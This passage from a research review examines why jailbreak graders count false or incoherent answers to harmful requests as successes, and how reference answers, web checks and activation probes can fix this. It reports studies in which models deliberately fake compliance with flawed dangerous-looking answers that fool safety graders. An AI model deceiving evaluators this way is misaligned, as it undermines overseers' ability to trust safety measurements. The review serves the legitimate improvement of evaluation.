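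The correction works only if the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. Picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, which the formula would count as knowing 28% of the answers. Partial knowledge also distorts the result. A model that could rule out two options on every question, but couldn't choose between the remaining two, would score 50%. The formula would credit it with knowing a third of the answers, although it might not be able to write any of them out.

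### False answers to harmful requests

In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that many apparent jailbreak successes were hallucinations, a term they used broadly for answers that were false, incoherent, off-topic or opposed to the request. Their grader added several checks to HarmBench's classifier, including comparisons with expert reference answers and tests of whether code ran.

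Human experts then reviewed 200 replies and judged 90 to be harmful. The table shows how many replies of each kind the graders counted as successes.

| Grader | Harmful replies counted (of 90) | Other replies counted (of 110) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 40 | 55 | 42% |
| HarmBench classifier | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| Mei and colleagues' grader | 68 | 11 | 86% |

Precision is the share of counted successes that the experts agreed with. The extra checks removed nearly three-quarters of the HarmBench classifier's false successes but only two of its real ones. The study doesn't report how many of those false successes were factual errors rather than incoherent or irrelevant text.

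In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues tested factual errors more directly. They instructed more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with text that looked dangerous but contained deliberate flaws. One answer depended on two chemicals that don't exist. They scored the replies with eight popular graders, including WildGuard and StrongREJECT, and all eight rated false answers as harmful. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard classifier made this error least often, but it also misses many answers that really are harmful, so its lower error rate may only mean that it labels few answers as harmful.

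When the researchers let each model choose between refusing, complying and pretending to comply, many models often pretended, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have the correct information, as with the censored Qwen models.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used 154 such answers to test fact-checking graders. The paper's own grader splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and checks that the steps are in a workable order. All the graders in the table ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

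| Grader | Deliberately false answers counted as successes |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES, which divides the request into sub-questions | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| Language-model judge | 57.8% |
| The same judge with web search | 57.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' step-by-step grader | 42.2% |

Giving an existing grader access to evidence barely helped. The step-by-step grader did best but still accepted more than 40% of the answers. The result also depended heavily on the grading model. When Wu and colleagues replaced Gemini with GLM-5, the share of answers accepted fell to 18.2%.

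Nobody checked that all 154 answers were false, so some of the accepted ones may have contained useful information. Deliberate falsehoods may also differ from fabrications. A model that has the right information can change one important detail and leave the rest correct, while one that lacks it may make several errors that are easier to find.

The same researchers rechecked replies that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Their grader rejected 26 of 51 in JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 in WildGuardMix and 15 of 68 in GPTFuzz, but none of the 77 in JailbreakQR. It rejected most of these for false claims or faulty procedures. No independent expert judged whether the grader or the original labels were right.

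The graders were also tested on harmless how-to instructions with the steps in an impossible order. StrongREJECT withdrew only 1.5% of its positive verdicts, while the step-by-step grader withdrew 61%. But the two were about equally accurate on 262 ordinary replies with human labels, at 92.0% and 91.6%, so validating them on such replies would give no reason to prefer the grader that checks facts.

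### Looking for falsehood in the activations

A model's activations might reveal a false answer that a reader can't recognise. Panfilov and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from honest and dishonest statements, then tested them on maths problems that Nikolić and colleagues had reworded to sound harmful, using the answer key to identify wrong answers. The probes worked well in larger models and poorly in small ones. In three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99% of the deliberately flawed answers to harmful requests and under 5% of ordinary replies.

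These probes are meant to detect an intention to deceive, so they may miss a fabrication by a model that doesn't know it is wrong. Detecting ignorance seems harder, and the results vary between models. Kazei found that activations in Qwen3-1.7B were at most three percentage points better than the question's wording and category at predicting whether an answer would be correct. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Meta had trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened this signal.

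### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | A specialist writes an answer to each question, and someone keeps the answers secure | The reference contains an error or omits another correct answer |
| Expert rubrics | A specialist lists what each answer needs, and a cheaper grader applies the list | The answer contains a serious error that the list doesn't cover |
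| Step-by-step web checks | About 20 cents an answer | The web lacks the evidence, or the grader misreads it |
| Harmless questions of equal difficulty | Little, if answer keys already exist | The model knows the harmless subject better, for example because of data filtering |
| A baseline without refusal training | A second version of the model, which outsiders rarely have | The edited model fabricates more than the baseline, and the grader rewards it |
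| Separate scores for refusing, abstaining, being wrong and being right | Little beyond the reference answers | Graders disagree about mixed replies |

Reference answers have the best evidence behind them, but they are expensive because each one needs a specialist. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the cost by having GPT-3.5 Turbo write the references. It reports that widely used GPT-4-based graders overestimated attack success by an average of 27% compared with manual analysis. However, a grader that relies on a model's reference will reward answers that share the model's mistakes, and many of the models that evaluators now test would outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo.

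Wu and colleagues' web checks cost about 20 cents an answer, less than the 37 cents that Souly and colleagues paid for one non-specialist rating. The checks suit a first pass over many answers, with specialists reviewing a sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones. However, the step-by-step grader sometimes accepted instructions that were true but too vague to follow.

Evaluators can use harmless questions to avoid handling dangerous answers. If an edited model gets 30% of ordinary virology questions right, an evaluator could take 30% as a rough estimate of its accuracy on hazardous questions of the same difficulty. Evaluators could match questions by how often specialists answer each one correctly, since similarly worded questions may not be equally difficult.

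Comparing against a baseline without refusal training helps even when the grader is too generous. If both versions of the model fabricate equally often, the undeserved credit cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The difference then measures what the edit changed, although neither score measures how much the model knows.

Separate scores preserve distinctions that are lost in a single average, but current grading schemes cover only some of them. Liu and colleagues sort replies into refusals, irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect answers, and successes, but have no category for replies such as "I don't know". Che and Li distinguish several kinds of abstention but put right and wrong answers in the same category. Their two human annotators agreed on 89% of labels, so people can apply such distinctions fairly consistently.

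If graders reported all four outcomes, the results for the model in the constructed example would go from 90 refusals, 8 wrong answers and 2 right ones to no refusals, 80 wrong answers and 20 right ones, with no abstentions in either case. If a stronger edit turned another model's abstentions into fabrications, the number of wrong answers would rise while the number of right ones stayed the same.
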